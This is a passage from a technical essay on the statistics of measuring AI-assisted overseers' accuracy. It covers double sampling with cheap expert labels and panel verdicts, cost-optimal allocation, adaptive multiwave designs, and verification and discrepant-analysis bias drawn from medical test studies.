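A judge can also report how likely an answer is to be correct instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to such graded scores by replacing the match rate with *soft agreement*, the average probability that the judge gives to the true verdict. They first recalibrate the scores, so that a score of 0.7, for instance, means that 70% of the items with that score are correct. The mean squared error of a recalibrated score is half of one minus its soft agreement *S*, which gives

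*K* = 1 − (1 − *S*) / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

If *S* is no higher than *p*, then *K* is at most 1 − 1/(2*p*), which can't exceed ½. For graded scores, however, the limit has been proved only for PPI++, not for every unbiased estimator.

The limit rises gradually as the judge becomes more accurate than what it evaluates. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as what it evaluates, with ε below 1, the gain is at most 2/ε. The expert in World B makes half as many errors as the overseer, so the limit is 4, well above the actual ceiling of 2.14.

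### Results on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues measured *K* on two benchmarks, using models from 2024 and earlier. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The researchers replaced its answer key with a judge model's answers, so a model's cheap score on a question was 1 when it chose the same option as the judge. The judges were GPT-4 (which answers 84% of the questions correctly), Llama 3 70B (79%), and Claude Sonnet.

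In an evaluation of six models, the ceiling exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below two, even when the judge was better than the model it judged, as when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot responses, and human experts provided the true preferences. The AI judges used for this benchmark agree with experts 85% of the time. The ceiling on savings stayed below a factor of two for all six chatbots, although it came close to two for some.

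When Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU answers by the probability it gave to each option, the gains rose for every model. They stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are slightly weaker. The ceiling slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is 5% less accurate than the judge.

A judge that is weaker overall may still be better in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated the ceiling for each of the 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the ceiling was below two in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the ceiling exceeded two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

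All these figures are upper limits that assume unlimited cheap scores. Dorner and colleagues reviewed earlier applications of PPI to model evaluation and found that the effective number of labels rarely rose by more than 50% and never doubled.

### What this means for AI-assisted overseers

Dorner and colleagues note that their limit needn't hold when judging a task is much easier than doing it. For example, a weak writer may still recognize a good essay. This exception doesn't help in an oversight study, because the overseer and the expert are both doing the same task of judging items.

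If a sandwiching experiment brings non-experts up to the level of experts, the single-expert labels can at most double the value of the panel's verdicts. The table shows the largest possible gain when the overseer's and the expert's errors are independent.

| Overseer's accuracy | Expert 80% accurate | Expert 90% accurate | Expert 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.47 | 2.49 | 4.58 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 2.14 | 3.73 |
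| 90% | 1.20 | 1.64 | 2.53 |
| 95% | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.81 |

The better the overseer, the less the expert's labels help to measure its accuracy. But a very accurate overseer takes fewer panel verdicts to measure with the same standard error. With 200 verdicts and no expert labels, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for an overseer that is right 70% of the time and 1.5 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

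Cheap labels are therefore most useful for weak overseers, such as unaided participants in a control group. Shared errors reduce the gain even for these overseers, lowering the ceiling in World D from 1.47 to 1.35.

### Getting more out of the cheap labels

Researchers can raise *K* by recording more than a yes or no from the expert. Suppose the expert in World A is sure about half the items and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, so overall accuracy is still 80%. If the overseer is equally accurate on both halves and the errors are independent within each, separating the sure labels from the unsure ones raises *K* from 0.17 to 0.32 and the ceiling from 1.20 to 1.47.

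Asking several experts helps more if they don't make the same mistakes, but three who always did would be no better than one. With three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time, scoring World A's overseer against their majority vote raises the ceiling to 1.61. Recording how many of the three agree with the overseer raises it to 2.09, because a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a split one. This slightly exceeds two without contradicting the theorem, because the recalibrated score's soft agreement (91.4%) is higher than the overseer's accuracy (90%).

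Features of the items can also help predict when a cheap label is right. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers 68.34% of the time, and a classifier then predicted which comparisons the model and the humans would agree on. In an oversight study, the topic or length of an answer might be useful predictors.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proves that extra information from a judge cannot increase the variance of an efficient estimator. This result holds for large samples, so with only 200 panel verdicts the number of groups still has to be small.

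### Recent measurements

Measured values of *K* are often low. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimated what share of human ratings each automatic scoring method could replace when researchers compare two machine translation systems. This share is the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, averaged over pairs of systems. On five of their datasets, the best method could replace between 9% and 19% of the human ratings. BLEU, an older measure based on word overlap, could replace only 0.3% to 1.4% on four of them. In their simulations of studies with limited human ratings, the methods with higher estimates did save more ratings.

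Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between two groups in which an AI judge scored 1,000 items and humans scored some of them. The gains were usually a little below the theoretical ceiling:

| *K* | Ceiling, 1/(1 − *K*) | Gain in Arawjo's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.06 in the worst case |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.57 on average, at least 1.36 |
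| 0.6 | 2.50 | about 2.3 |

Arawjo recommends aiming for a *K* of at least 0.4 and not using an AI judge if *K* is below 0.2. By this rule, the expert labels would be worth using in World B but not in World A. The rule seems too strict for expert labels that already exist, because using them costs nothing and even a small gain helps. If the researchers still have to pay for the labels, a gain of at most 20% is a weak reason to collect them, and the decision depends on what an expert label costs compared with a panel verdict.

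## How many items to send to the panel

The running example combined 1,000 single-expert labels with 200 panel verdicts. Whether the labels were worth buying depends on how much a verdict costs relative to a label. If one verdict costs as much as 20 labels, the 1,000 labels cost as much as 50 verdicts but improve the estimate only as much as about 30 extra verdicts would. The researchers would have done better to skip the labels and send 250 items to the panel. If one verdict costs as much as 100 labels, the 1,000 labels cost only as much as ten verdicts and are well worth buying.

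The *cost ratio* *R* is the cost of one panel verdict divided by the cost of one cheap label. It depends mostly on how the panel works. If three experts each spend as long on an item as the single expert did, then as long again discussing it, *R* is 6. If the single expert gives a ten-minute opinion and each of three panelists spends an hour, *R* is 18. If a language model gives the cheap labels, *R* could be in the thousands.

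### The best split of a fixed budget

Let us count all costs in cheap labels, so that *N* labels and *n* verdicts cost *N* + *Rn*. Write *f* for the fraction *n*/*N* that goes to the panel. Multiplying the variance of Tenenbein's estimate by the cost of the study gives

variance × cost = *p*(1 − *p*) [(1 − *K*)/*f* + *K*] (1 + *Rf*).

The size of the study has dropped out, so the best *f* is the same for a small budget and a large one. It is also the same whether the researchers want the lowest variance for a given budget or the lowest cost for a given variance. When we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on *f*: (1 − *K*)/*f*, which falls as *f* rises, and *KRf*, which grows. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

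*f* = √[(1 − *K*)/(*KR*)].

If this comes out above 1, the panel should see every item.

The alternative is to spend the whole budget on the panel and buy no cheap labels. Compared with that, the best split multiplies the variance by

(√(1 − *K*) + √(*K*/*R*))².

The second term reflects what the cheap labels cost. It vanishes as *R* grows, which leaves the factor 1 − *K* that the last section derived for free labels. Setting the whole expression equal to 1 gives the break-even cost ratio,

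*R* = (1 + √(1 − *K*)) / (1 − √(1 − *K*)).

Below this ratio, cheap labels are a waste of money, however the researchers divide the budget.

The table applies these formulas to World A (overseer 90% accurate, expert 80%) and World B (the reverse). The middle column is World A with an expert who also marks which labels they are sure of, as in the last section. Each cell gives the share of items to send to the panel and the reduction in variance compared with using the panel alone.

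| Cost ratio *R* | World A, *K* = 0.17 | World A with sure and unsure labels, *K* = 0.32 | World B, *K* = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | panel alone | panel alone | send 38%, cut 4% |
| 10 | panel alone | panel alone | send 30%, cut 16% |
| 20 | panel alone | send 33%, cut 10% | send 21%, cut 28% |
| 50 | send 31%, cut 6% | send 21%, cut 18% | send 13%, cut 38% |
| 100 | send 22%, cut 9% | send 15%, cut 22% | send 9%, cut 43% |
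| Break-even *R* | 22 | 10 | 5.3 |

Researchers should check the break-even ratio before using the formula for *f*, because the formula only gives the best way to use cheap labels once they have decided to buy them. In World A with *R* = 20, the formula gives a fraction of 50%, but the variance of this design is 0.7% higher than that of using the panel alone.

The fraction sent to the panel doesn't need to be exact. In World B with *R* = 20, sending twice or half the best fraction cuts the variance by 23%, compared with 28% at the best fraction. A wrong guess about *K* does more harm when it leads researchers to buy expert labels they don't need, but the loss is still moderate. If they plan for World B and send 21% of items to the panel when they are in World A, their variance is 7% higher than with the panel alone.

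### Labels that already exist, and overseers who cost money

Often a dataset comes with expert labels that somebody else has paid for. The break-even ratio is then irrelevant, and the whole budget should go to the panel. The number of verdicts needed for a target variance *V* is

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *K*) / [*V* − *p*(1 − *p*)*K*/*N*].

For a standard error of 2 points with 1,000 existing labels, this gives 195 verdicts in World A, compared with 225 without the labels. In World B, it gives 238 instead of 400.

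The overseer's own costs work in the opposite direction. Every item in the study needs an overseer's verdict, whether or not the panel sees it, and a person working with an AI model may take longer over an item than the expert does. If an overseer's verdict costs *h* cheap labels, an item costs 1 + *h* before it reaches the panel, and the best fraction becomes

*f* = √[(1 − *K*)(1 + *h*)/(*KR*)].

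With *h* = 4 and *R* = 20 in World B, the share of items to send to the panel rises from 21% to 47%. The reduction in variance shrinks from 28% to 8%, because an item that only the expert checks is no longer cheap. It is therefore usually best to send a large share of items to the panel in an experiment with paid participants, while an experiment with an AI overseer can include many items that the panel never sees.

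The number of available items may also be limited. In World B with *R* = 100, a budget equal to the cost of 21,000 cheap labels is best spent on about 2,020 labels and 190 verdicts. If the researchers have only 1,000 items, they should label them all and spend the rest of the budget on 200 verdicts, which gives a variance about 5% higher than the best split would.

### The same rule for a weak and a strong rater

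Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a similar rule for evaluations that combine a cheap "weak rater" with an expensive "strong rater". Their first proposition covers designs in which every item has the same chance of going to the strong rater. Let *m* be the weak rater's mean squared error divided by the variance of the strong ratings. The best chance is then

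√[*m* / ((1 − *m*)*R*)],

or 1 if *m* is at least *R*/(*R* + 1). This is the formula for *f* above with *m* in place of 1 − *K*.

The two rules differ because Angelopoulos and colleagues start from the untuned form of prediction-powered inference, which uses the cheap scores as they are. In World A, the raw scores have a mean squared error of 0.20 and the true scores have a variance of only 0.09, so their rule sends every item to the panel. In World B, *m* is 0.10/0.16, or 0.625, while 1 − *K* is 0.47. With *R* = 20, their rule sends 29% of items to the panel and cuts the variance by 14%, half the reduction from Tenenbein's estimator. Replacing each raw score with the overseer's success rate in its group makes *m* equal to 1 − *K*, and the rules then agree. In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues did recalibrate the weak ratings first.

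When the cap at 1 applies, every item should get both ratings, so the study still pays for the cheap labels. This is different from the break-even point, where the cheap labels start to pay for themselves. In World A, with recalibrated scores, the cap applies only when *R* is below about 5, but the cheap labels don't break even until *R* reaches 22.

### Sending more of the uncertain items

So far, every item has had the same chance of reaching the panel. But in World A, the panel upholds the overseer on 97% of agreed items and only 69% of disputed ones, so verdicts on disputed items are much harder to predict and researchers learn more from them. In 1992, Haitovsky and Rapp proposed drawing the second sample separately within each category of the cheap classification, a design they called *conditional resampling*.

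For a fixed number of verdicts, the variance is lowest when an item's chance of selection is proportional to the standard deviation of the true scores in its group. That standard deviation is √(*r*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the overseer's success rate in the group. Survey statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. The standard deviation is 0.16 for agreed items and 0.46 for disputed ones, so a disputed item should be about 2.8 times as likely to go to the panel. Of 200 verdicts, 100 should go to the 740 agreed items and 100 to the 260 disputed ones.

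The researchers must then correct for the imbalance in the analysis. The panel's raw average over these 200 items would be about 83%, well below the true 90%, because half of them are disputes. The group weights in Tenenbein's formula already make this correction.

With this split, 200 verdicts and 1,000 labels are worth 297 verdicts in World A instead of 231, and 429 in World B instead of 348. The gain can exceed the ceiling from the last section because that ceiling applies only when the researchers ignore the cheap scores when choosing items. Using the scores this way also changes which studies should buy cheap labels at all. The next table shows the reduction in variance compared with spending everything on the panel, when the researchers choose the best fractions for each design.

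| Cost ratio *R* | World A, equal rates | World A, unequal rates | World B, equal rates | World B, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | 4% | 4% | 19% |
| 10 | none | 13% | 16% | 31% |
| 20 | none | 20% | 28% | 42% |
| 100 | 9% | 29% | 43% | 55% |
| Break-even *R* | 22 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

In World A, the break-even ratio falls from 22 to 5. Expert labels that were too expensive to use as a substitute for panel verdicts can still be worth buying to help choose which items to send to the panel.

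A group's share of the verdicts should be proportional to *w*√(*r*(1 − *r*)). For agreed items, this is the square root of P(both right) × P(both wrong). For disputed items, it is the square root of P(only overseer right) × P(only expert right). If the two judges' errors are independent, both products equal *a*(1 − *a*)*e*(1 − *e*), where *a* and *e* are the judges' accuracies. The best split is then equal, as with the 100 and 100 above, whatever the accuracies are, so researchers can use it without knowing *K*.

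When the overseer and the expert share errors, the best split sends more verdicts to agreed items. In World D, where both are wrong on 12% of items, about 139 of the 200 verdicts should go to agreed items and 61 to disputed ones, which is close to what a simple random sample would give. An equal split would produce a variance 13% higher than simple random sampling. Sending only disputed items would miss every shared error, though a later section shows that it can work for comparing two overseers.

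### Rates that vary from item to item

The second proposition of Angelopoulos and colleagues extends the idea to individual items. Suppose the researchers can predict *u*, the weak rater's squared error on each item. They should then send each item to the strong rater with probability proportional to √*u*, up to a threshold above which they send every item. The threshold has no formula, but a computer can find it by trying a range of values.

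The estimator is again prediction-powered inference, but with weighted corrections. If an item had a one-in-four chance of being sent, the difference between its two ratings counts four times, because it also represents three similar items that the panel didn't rate. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions of *u* are bad, but bad predictions make it less precise, especially when they are overconfident. An item with a 2% chance of selection counts 50 times if it is drawn, so one unexpected mistake by the weak rater can change the estimate substantially.

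The gain over a single rate depends on how widely the weak rater's reliability varies across items. If it is equally reliable on every item, the two policies are the same. In simulations with yes-or-no ratings, the gain was largest when the weak rater was almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on others, and the researchers could tell which were which.

On real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The strong rater was the majority of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the weak rater was the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. They used data from other pairs of models to train Gemma to predict Gemini's choices and to set the sampling rates in advance. To reach a root mean squared error of 5 points, the policy with item-by-item rates needed about 40% of the budget required with the strong rater alone.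 It needed about 50% on a subset of only the comparisons where Gemma was most or least certain.

An oversight study would probably save less than this. Both raters were language models, and one had learned to imitate the other, whereas an expert giving quick labels has not been trained to match the panel. Results were mixed when human ratings served as the truth. The method consistently improved on human labels alone in testing whether a question-answering system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited. For summaries in several languages, the weak rater was poor and the gains were small, even when the team gave the policy exact information about where the weak rater was wrong.

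Item-by-item rates were often little better than one well-chosen rate for all items. They were clearly better on the Chatbot Arena subset, where easy and hard comparisons differed widely. Elsewhere, the weak rater's stated confidence predicted its errors poorly, and a policy based on the true errors often did much better. For an oversight study, setting one rate for each of a few groups, based on agreement and the expert's own confidence, seems a better starting point than setting a separate rate for each item.

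### Finding *K* without wasting verdicts

The best design depends on *K*, but researchers must choose a design before they have the panel verdicts needed to estimate *K*, which is often called the *cold-start* problem. A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate. Suppose 50 pilot items in World A include 13 disputes. The overseer's estimated success rate on disputes then has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Moving that rate one standard error in either direction, with the rate on agreed items held fixed, gives estimates of *K* ranging from 0.07 to 0.28 and break-even ratios ranging from 54 to 12.

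When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no related data, they sent the first 200 items to the strong rater and used those ratings to set the rates for the rest. They also kept the 200 ratings in the final estimate. The overall gains were smaller than with rates set in advance, but the method consistently saved ratings after the first 200. In our example, the panel gives only 200 verdicts in total, so a pilot of that length would leave none for the rest of the study.

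In a *multiwave* design, the panel judges a first batch of items, the researchers use the results to choose sampling rates for the next batch, and so on. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) develops such a design for auditing medical records. At one HIV clinic in Nashville, checking the full records of about 4,000 patients costs over $60,000 a year, so checking only the most informative records could save a good deal.

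The method groups records by their values in the unaudited database and uses half the audits on equal numbers of records from each group. It then estimates the error rates and calculates the best allocation for the second half. In most simulations with 400 audits among 10,000 records, this was more than 90% as efficient as the ideal design, which requires knowing the error rates from the start. In another simulation, adding a third wave of audits left efficiency at 88% of the ideal design's.

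Lotspeich and colleagues also tried the method on 2,012 of the clinic's patients, whose records had all been checked already. With 200 audits, the variance was 86% lower than with simple random sampling, but only 14% lower than with a non-adaptive design that took roughly equal numbers from each group. Most of the gain therefore came from balancing the groups. The 86% figure won't carry over to overseer accuracy, because this study estimated the association between two variables, and the database recorded the outcome for only 8% of patients, so a simple random sample contained very few of them.

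Old audits can also inform the first wave. The team planning an audit of 500 tuberculosis cases in five countries had 40 validated records from 2009 and 2010. They did not fully trust such old data, so they chose to base only the first 250 audits on it and then recalculate. Oversight researchers could use panel verdicts from a previous experiment in the same way. If the old error rates no longer apply, the new study loses some precision, but its estimate remains valid as long as the analysis uses the actual selection rates.

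Adaptive sampling complicates the analysis. If the first wave happens to find no errors among the agreed items, the researchers send few agreed items in the second wave, so the misleading result has little chance of being corrected. If the first wave finds too many errors, they send more agreed items, and the extra verdicts dilute the mistake. Pooling all the verdicts as if they came from one sample would therefore make the overseer look slightly too good.

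Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by weighting each wave separately. Suppose every item has a 10% chance of selection in the first wave, and a disputed item that was not selected has a 20% chance in the second. A disputed item drawn in the second wave then counts 1/(0.9 × 0.2), or about 5.6, times. Each wave gives its own estimate for the whole set, and the method averages these estimates using weights fixed beforehand. Kluger and Bates proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples, provided that no item's chance of selection gets too close to 0 or 1. That condition rules out dropping the agreed items just because the first wave found no errors among them.

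In five experiments, one on synthetic data and four on real data about housing, forests and proteins, Kluger and Bates used a quarter to a third of the labels for a uniform first wave. Adaptive sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with up to about 1.8 times as many labels. Going from two waves to six helped a little in some experiments, and 26 waves were no better than six. The 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage. These studies used 1,000 to 5,000 labels and estimated regression coefficients and a quantile, so the gains for a simple accuracy figure from 200 verdicts could be quite different.

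For our 1,000 items, two waves of 100 verdicts would be a reasonable plan. The first could take 50 agreed and 50 disputed items. The panel should reject the judges' shared verdict on one or two of the 50 agreed items if the judges' errors are independent, as in World A, and on about eight in World D. That difference is enough to tell whether the second wave should keep the equal split or shift towards agreed items.

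### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

All these designs aim for a precise estimate, but sometimes researchers only need to decide whether an overseer is good enough. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a policy for such decisions, called SCALE. It tests which of two specified values is the true share of items with some property, such as whether an overseer is wrong on 10% or 20% of items.

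The researchers acquire a fixed pool of items. For each item, SCALE gets either the true label from a human or a cheap label from an AI judge. If it uses the AI judge, it may then also send the item to a human, with a probability that depends on the AI's label and on which hypothesis the data so far support better. Each label updates the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under the two hypotheses. The test stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. If the pool runs out first, a conventional fixed-size test decides between the hypotheses.

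Ham and colleagues simulated deciding whether 10% or 20% of items have a property, with an AI judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. If the property is that the overseer is wrong, the 10% case matches World A exactly. Acquiring an item and asking the AI each cost one unit. The table shows the savings over the cheaper of two alternatives, using only humans or only the AI, when the probability of each type of wrong decision could be at most 1%.

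| Cost of a human label | Saving from SCALE |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | none |

SCALE used human labels almost every time when they were very cheap and relied almost entirely on the AI when they were very expensive. With a human cost of 10, the saving grew from 35% to 39% as the permitted error probability fell from 5% to 0.01%. The alternatives could also stop early, so the savings came from mixing the two sources, not just from ending the test sooner.

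A saving of 36% at a cost ratio of 10 is much more than double sampling offers in World A, but in these simulations SCALE had the AI judge's error rates in advance. The AI's reports were therefore useful evidence even without any human labels. An oversight study would have to estimate those rates first. Ham and colleagues do this with a pilot in which humans label items until they have found a minimum number with each true answer, and they widen the stopping limits to allow for errors in the estimates. With an overseer who is right 90% of the time, finding 50 mistakes would take about 500 panel verdicts. At ten units each, these would cost 5,000 units, compared with about 1,700 for the entire human-only test. SCALE would save money only if the researchers could reuse the same pilot for many tests and the error rates stayed the same across them.

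## Why the subsample must be random

Tenenbein's estimator takes the overseer's success rates on the items the panel has judged and applies them to the rest. In our example, the panel upheld the overseer on 97.1% of 140 agreed items, and the estimate assumes roughly the same rate for the other 600. Random selection justifies that assumption because an item's chance of being drawn doesn't depend on how hard it is or how careless the expert was that day. The 140 items and the other 600 therefore differ only by chance, which the standard error already covers.

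Researchers therefore don't need a theory of why the expert makes mistakes. The expert may be biased, may guess, or may repeat the overseer's errors. Any of these affects how much the expert's labels help, but the estimate stays valid.

The items don't all need the same chance of selection. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain that methods of this kind require researchers to control each item's chance of selection, which may depend on anything recorded for every item. The researchers then weight each verdict by one divided by its item's chance. With the even split from the last section, each of the 100 agreed verdicts stands for 7.4 items and each of the 100 disputed ones for 2.6.

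The weights can't be calculated if nobody knows each item's chance of selection, as when team members forward whatever items look interesting, or for items that had no chance of selection. *Metric Match* (2026) uses labels from several models to decide which texts humans should annotate, instead of drawing them at random. If an algorithm leaves some items no chance of selection, the researchers can't get a confidence interval from the sampling design alone, even though a well-chosen subset might represent the full set better than an unlucky random one.

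### Sending only the disputed items

The subsample would not be random if the panel received every item on which the overseer and the expert disagree, and no others. This is the most tempting shortcut because items on which they agree look settled, and the money seems better spent on disputes.

In World A (overseer 90% accurate, expert 80%, independent errors), the panel would judge 260 disputes and uphold the overseer on 180 of them, or 69%. Counting all 740 agreed items as right gives 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. This is two points too high because it includes 20 items that the overseer and the expert both got wrong and the panel never saw.

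The 92% estimate is only two points off, much closer to the truth than the apparent accuracy of 74%. But the error always equals the share of items on which both judges are wrong, and the disputes contain no information about that share.

| | Both wrong | True accuracy | Score from disputes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: independent errors | 2% | 90% | 92% |
| World B: independent errors | 2% | 80% | 82% |
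| World D: shared errors | 12% | 70% | 82% |
| Expert repeats all the overseer's mistakes | 10% | 90% | 100% |

In the last row, an overseer that is wrong on 100 items gets a perfect score, because the panel upholds it in every dispute.

Medical researchers call this procedure *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test, the resolver, only where the two disagree. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, criticized its use in evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia because the resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity were too high, even with a perfect resolver.

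The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example with 220 patients in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The new and old tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver finds the new test right on eight of the nine disputed patients, which raises its score to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the patients they agreed on. The new test was therefore right on 212 patients, or 96.4%, so the original agreement rate was closer to the truth than the resolved one. The error in sensitivity is larger, with 97.8% in the revised table compared with a true figure of 86.3%.

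The FDA also points out that revising the table can only improve the apparent agreement, even if the disputes are resolved by coin flip. In World A, coin flips would settle about 130 of the 260 disputes in the overseer's favor and raise its score from 74% to 87%.

The remedy is to send the panel some agreed items as well. Under the guidance, the panel can review either a random subset of all cases, or every dispute plus a random sample of the agreements if the analysis adjusts for the different sampling rates.

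The practice has continued despite criticism. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a study of a test for respiratory viruses, retested only the disputed specimens for four viruses and used the majority of the three results as the standard for judging both original tests. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* was more careful. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disputes, but the researchers wrote that this did not establish which result was correct, and they changed none of the results.

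AI researchers do something similar when they build reference labels. For the programming problems in *FindTheFlaws*, described in the first section, a lecturer decided the label only where the two programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label. If both programmers agreed with an original label that was wrong, the error is still in the dataset.

### Verification bias

Discrepant analysis is an extreme case of *verification bias*. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so a study of biopsied men includes few of the cancers that the blood test missed. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's sensitivity and specificity.

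This bias would arise in an oversight study if the panel mostly checked answers the overseer had accepted, perhaps because wrongly accepted answers seem more dangerous. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct and the overseer's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It accepts 500 answers and rejects 500, and the panel checks 160 of the accepted ones and 40 of the rejected ones.

| | All items | Sent to panel | Panel says yes | Panel says no |
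|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer says yes | 500 | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| Overseer says no | 500 | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Calculated from the panel's 200 items alone, the overseer's sensitivity would be 144/148, or 97%, and its specificity 36/52, or 69%. The overseer would look lenient even though it is balanced.

Begg and Greenes's correction scales each row up to its full size. Multiplying the first row by 500/160 and the second by 500/40 gives 450, 50, 50 and 450 items, which restores both figures to 90%. Tenenbein's method uses the same arithmetic, and Ham and colleagues class both methods as two-phase sampling. But in Tenenbein's method, researchers choose the items at random, while Begg and Greenes's also covers items that somebody else chose, assuming that only the overseer's verdict influenced the choice.

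In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle sampling for breast cancer, correcting for verification bias lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% and hardly changed specificity. Many researchers have missed this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had unrecognized verification bias, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

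If the expert's label also influenced which items went to the panel, the researchers need a separate row for each combination of verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method in this way to three screening tests for prostate cancer. When more factors influenced the selection, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) suggest multiple imputation in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. With multiple imputation, a statistical model uses everything recorded about an item to fill in its missing verdict several times, and the spread among the completed datasets shows how uncertain the filled-in values are.

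The correction can be imprecise even when its assumption holds. Each of the four correct answers that the panel found among the rejected items above represents 12.5 items. If the random subsample had happened to include two such answers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 95%, and with six it would have been 86%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that such methods are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

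### Missing verdicts and unrecorded difficulty

A randomly drawn subsample can still become selective, because the panel may not return a verdict on every item. Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish haphazard losses, such as a dropped blood sample, from losses that have a reason. Losing a verdict because a file failed to save reduces precision but causes no bias. But if the panel runs out of time on the longest proofs, or can't agree on the hardest ones, the items left in the sample will be easier than the full set.

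Suppose half of the items in World A are easy and half are hard. The overseer is right on 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, and the expert is right on 80% of both. The researchers send 100 of each to the panel, which judges all the easy items but declines half of the hard ones. On average, the overseer is right on 139 of the 150 items the panel judges, or 92.7%.

Weighting by agreement hardly helps. Among the returned items, the overseer is right on 98.1% of agreements and 76.0% of disputes, both higher than the true rates of 97.3% and 69.2%. Tenenbein's formula gives 92.3%, still more than two points too high.

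If the researchers had recorded which items were hard, they could fix this by weighting easy and hard items equally, which gives (98% + 82%)/2 = 90%. Without that record, nothing in the data looks suspicious. Agreed items make up 75.6% of the returned sample and 74% of the full set, a difference well within chance. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend comparing verified and unverified cases on every recorded characteristic. A clear difference is a useful warning, but as de Groot and colleagues note, no check of the data can rule out a cause that nobody recorded.

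More sophisticated estimators have the same weakness. In a simulation for *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), cases with high values of the outcome were two, five or ten times as likely as the others to receive a true label. Every version of PPI in the comparison gave biased regression coefficients, and so did regression on the labelled data alone. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

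Researchers can at least bound the effect of missing verdicts by counting them all as overseer mistakes and then all as successes. With 50 of 200 verdicts missing, the overseer's accuracy could be anywhere from 69.5% to 94.5%, before allowing for sampling error. The width of this range equals the share of verdicts missing, so even ten missing verdicts would leave a range of five percentage points. The FDA mentions a similar pair of calculations as one option when the test under study gives unclear results, and warns that discarding such results will probably bias the estimates. An overseer's "not sure" verdicts should therefore stay in the analysis too.

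Replacing the missing panel verdicts with the single-expert labels is a poor solution. In the example, the expert agrees with the overseer on only about 69% of hard items, although the overseer is right on 82% of them. Using the expert's labels for the 50 declined items would lower the estimate to 86.8%.

De Groot and colleagues call this mixing of standards *differential verification* and give an example from emergency medicine. Doctors tested whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Of those who could, most had only a follow-up telephone call, but 181 had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used those 181 to estimate what X-rays would have shown for the whole group, the test's reliability in ruling out fractures fell below the desired 97%.

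Extra money would be better spent on a second random draw. The researchers could pick 25 of the 50 declined items at random, give the panel more time or another specialist, and count each resulting verdict twice. This removes the bias if the panel decides all 25.

### When the verified items come from a different mix

Sometimes the verified items are not a random sample of the items being evaluated. For example, a team may want to use last year's panel verdicts with this year's items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the least precise method in the earlier comparison, is the right one for this situation.

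One simulation used an AI judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Half of the 1,000 answers in the test set were correct, but the share of correct answers among the 200 verified ones varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased throughout. PPI and an estimator with the same form as Tenenbein's were biased whenever the share among the verified answers differed from 50%.

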